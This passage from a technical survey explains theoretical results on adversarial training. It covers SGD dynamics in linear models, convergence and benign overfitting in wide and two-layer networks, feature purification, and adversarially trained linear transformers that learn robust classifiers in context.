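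For linear models, Sabelli derives equations rather than bounds for the entire path of SGD. The inputs come from one or two Gaussian distributions, which may vary more in some directions than in others, and the attacks have an ℓ2 budget. Each step uses a new example, and the number of steps is proportional to the dimension d. As d grows, the randomness of the path averages out, and the robust risk after each step approaches the solution of a system of differential equations. The result covers squared and logistic loss, among others.

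Each example appears only once, so the model has no fixed training set to overfit. The equations therefore can't reproduce robust overfitting, but they isolate the attack's effect on optimisation.

In least squares without noise or an attack, every example has zero error at the true weights, so SGD stops when it reaches them, even at a constant learning rate. Under attack, the errors never vanish. With inputs of variance 1, true weights of length 1 and a budget of 0.5, the true weights are still the most robust, but the attacker can shift every prediction by 0.5, so SGD started at the true weights would leave them at the first step. This explains the earlier result that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the optimum. The weights may still settle close to it, at a distance that depends on the learning rate.

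The learning rate and ℓ2 penalty that adjust during training, as mentioned earlier, both depend on q, the length of the weights divided by the typical prediction error on unperturbed inputs. The attack in effect multiplies the learning rate by

1 + √(2/π) ε q

and adds a penalty of

(ε² + √(2/π) ε/q) / (1 + √(2/π) ε q).

At a budget of 0.5, a model with q = 1 has an effective learning rate 1.4 times the nominal one and a penalty of 0.46. When the model becomes more accurate and q reaches 10, the effective learning rate rises to 5.0 times the nominal one and the penalty falls to 0.06. A learning rate that suits the start of training may therefore be too high later.

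Sabelli compares two ideal schedules that adjust the learning rate at every step: the Polyak step size, which brings the weights closer to the optimum as fast as possible, and exact line search, which reduces the robust risk as fast as possible. When the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, line search can take far smaller steps than the Polyak rule, which makes it slower. A large budget reduces this difference because the penalty from the attack evens out the directions. Both schedules require information that an engineer wouldn't have, such as the true weights.

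Part of the budget question has an exact answer in the limit of a very small learning rate. When labels are noiseless and inputs have equal variance in every direction, training returns the true weights if the budget is below the 0.80 threshold mentioned earlier, and all-zero weights if it is above √(π/2) ≈ 1.25. At a budget of 1, each learned weight is half its true value.

For unequal variances, let λⱼ be the variance in direction j and xⱼ the true weight in that direction. The thresholds become

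lower = √(2/π) · √( Σ xⱼ² / Σ (xⱼ²/λⱼ) ),

upper = √(π/2) · √( Σ λⱼ²xⱼ² / Σ λⱼxⱼ² ).

When two directions have equal true weights but variances of 1 and 0.01, the lower threshold drops to 0.11 and the upper one stays at 1.25. So one useful direction with low variance is enough to make accuracy and robustness conflict at small budgets.

### Wide networks and learned features

For neural networks, even proving that adversarial training reaches a low training loss is difficult. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) proves it for very wide networks, whose weights barely move from their random starting values. The network is then almost linear in its weights, although not in its inputs, so the outer minimisation behaves much like a convex problem. The result doesn't bound the error on new data.

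*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and Arora, 2024) points out two further restrictions in the analysis by Gao and colleagues. The analysis covers a modified algorithm that pulls the weights back whenever they move too far from their starting values, and it assumes that a robust network exists near those values. According to Wang and colleagues, later work showed this assumption to be invalid. Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved convergence in more detail for well-separated data, and Li and Telgarsky (2023) added guarantees on new data for shallow networks with early stopping. Both still keep the weights close to their starting values, which Wang and colleagues describe as at odds with robustness. Extra width makes convergence easier to prove under this constraint, but that doesn't show that it makes the network more robust.

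Allen-Zhu and Li, in *Feature Purification* (2020), study a two-layer ReLU network that does learn features. Each input combines noise with a few of many possible hidden features. Ordinary training gives each hidden unit a useful feature plus a faint mixture of many others. The mixture hardly matters for an ordinary input, which contains only a few features, but an attacker can add a little of all the features at once. Adversarial training removes much of the mixture, which they call purification.

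They prove that, at a certain perturbation radius, the ordinarily trained network is vulnerable, but adversarial training that starts from this network makes it robust to every perturbation of that size, even if training uses only a simple one-step attack. They also prove that neither linear classifiers nor the approximation that keeps the weights near their starting values can withstand attacks of the same radius on these data, and adding parameters alone can't make them robust. Robustness here depends on whether training changes the hidden features, which it can't do in Hassani and Javanmard's random-features model because the first layer is frozen.

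A network can also learn the wrong features. Wang and colleagues describe a study by Li and Li (2023) in which each input contains one meaningful patch among noisy ones. By memorising the noisy patches, a network can fit the attacked training data without learning a rule that is robust on new data. This is a simple theoretical model of robust overfitting, but it requires data with that structure.

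### Benign overfitting in a two-layer network

Wang and colleagues prove that adversarial training can fit noisy labels without harming robustness, as Chen, Cao and Gu had reported for linear classifiers. They argue that the earlier work did not show that the trained linear model has a small robust training error, which leaves open whether it fits the attacked data.

Their own data come from two clouds centred on μ and −μ, with independent noise in each coordinate, and at most a small fraction β of the labels are wrong. The network has m hidden units, a fixed output layer and small random starting weights. Training uses full-batch gradient descent on the logistic loss, and the analysis assumes the attacker always finds the worst ℓ2 perturbation. The training budget ε can be as large as the length of μ, which is enough for an attacker to make the two classes indistinguishable.

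With enough training, the robust training loss approaches zero, and the network classifies every attacked training example according to its given label, even if that label is wrong. Its standard error on new data is at most

β + 2 exp(−c n‖μ‖⁴/d),

where c is a constant that depends on the noise distribution. A similar bound holds for the robust error, but only if ε/‖μ‖ is below a small constant times √(n‖μ‖²/d). Since the theorem also requires d to be much larger than n‖μ‖², the budget must be a small fraction of the distance from each class centre to the boundary.

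Width hardly matters in this theorem, since ReLU networks need only about log n hidden units and the width m doesn't appear in the error bounds. The bounds loosen with more dimensions per example and tighten with more examples or a greater distance between the classes. In the proof, so few units are enough because, at these budgets, adversarial training stays close to ordinary training and the network's predictions change almost linearly at each step. The theorem therefore extends the linear theory to networks that behave much like linear models, but it doesn't show what deeper feature learning can do.

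Like the linear result, the theorem requires at least about n² log n dimensions, or about 46,000 for 100 examples, ignoring constants. This condition eventually fails in the proportional limit.

In the experiments, Wang and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,000 hidden units on 100 examples, a tenth of them with wrong labels. The input had 500 to 1,500 dimensions, far fewer than the theorem requires. The robust training loss still went to zero, and the robust test error approached 10%, the share of wrong labels. A larger budget, more dimensions or less distance between the classes raised the robust test error.

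These results are compatible with the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues saw on photographs, because they concern simpler data and budgets that are small relative to the distance between classes. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which small budgets also prevented overfitting on real data. They leave open the cases where the budget is moderate or where the dimension and the number of examples are similar.

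### Transformers that learn from examples in the prompt

Adversarial training normally has to be repeated for every new task. In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, Kumano (2026) asks whether a model can learn robustness once and reuse it. A transformer can learn a task in context, meaning it uses labelled examples in its input to predict the label of a new, unlabelled example without changing its weights. Kumano studies transformers with linear attention, a simplified form of standard attention.

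Each task consists of two Gaussian clouds with class means μ and −μ and noise covariance Σ, rotated in a random direction that the transformer has to infer. The attacker perturbs only the new input, not the labelled examples. The ℓ2 budget is the same in training and testing and can take any value below the length of μ.

Apart from the rotation, the most robust classifier for such a task has weights

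(Σ + τI)⁻¹ μ,

where τ is the number for which τ times the length of these weights equals the budget. In the earlier example of two inputs with unequal noise, the most accurate classifier weights the less noisy input 30 times as heavily as the other. At a budget of 0.3, τ is about 0.13, and the most robust classifier weights it only 2.5 times as heavily.

The transformer needs enough layers to compute such weights from the examples. Each layer can apply the covariance once more, so L layers can combine μ, Σμ, …, Σ^(L−1)μ. Kumano proves that r layers are enough, where r is the number of different noise variances among the directions in which the classes differ, so the example needs two. Depth therefore has the role that width has in other theories, and the depth required depends on these variances rather than on the number of training examples.

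Suppose that training finds the weights with the lowest adversarial loss over T tasks, each with N examples. On a new task, the robust error then exceeds the lowest possible by at most a constant times

1/√T + 1/N.

The constant depends on the dimension, so this isn't a result in the proportional limit. The result holds for any strictly convex, decreasing loss with bounded first and second derivatives, which includes the logistic loss but not the hinge loss. As with the Gaussian clouds earlier, the choice among such losses doesn't affect the final error with unlimited data.

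Ordinary training can't achieve the same result when r is at least 2. Even with unlimited tasks and examples, its robust error stays above the minimum by a fixed amount, because the model learns to compute the most accurate classifier instead of the most robust one. When r is 1, the two classifiers are the same. Robustness also requires more examples in the prompt. Kumano gives a case in which one example is enough to come within a fixed distance of the lowest standard error, but coming equally close to the lowest robust error takes on the order of √d examples. Schmidt and colleagues had found the same difference for training data.

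Most of these theorems assume that training has reached the minimum. For gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps), Kumano proves convergence only for two layers and r of at most 2, when just one of the weight matrices in the last layer is trained.

Experiments on six-layer transformers with standard softmax attention suggest that the benefit isn't limited to the simplified model. Kumano trained the transformers on pairs of image classes and tested them on classes not used in training. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered standard accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. On Caltech-256, it raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered standard accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%.
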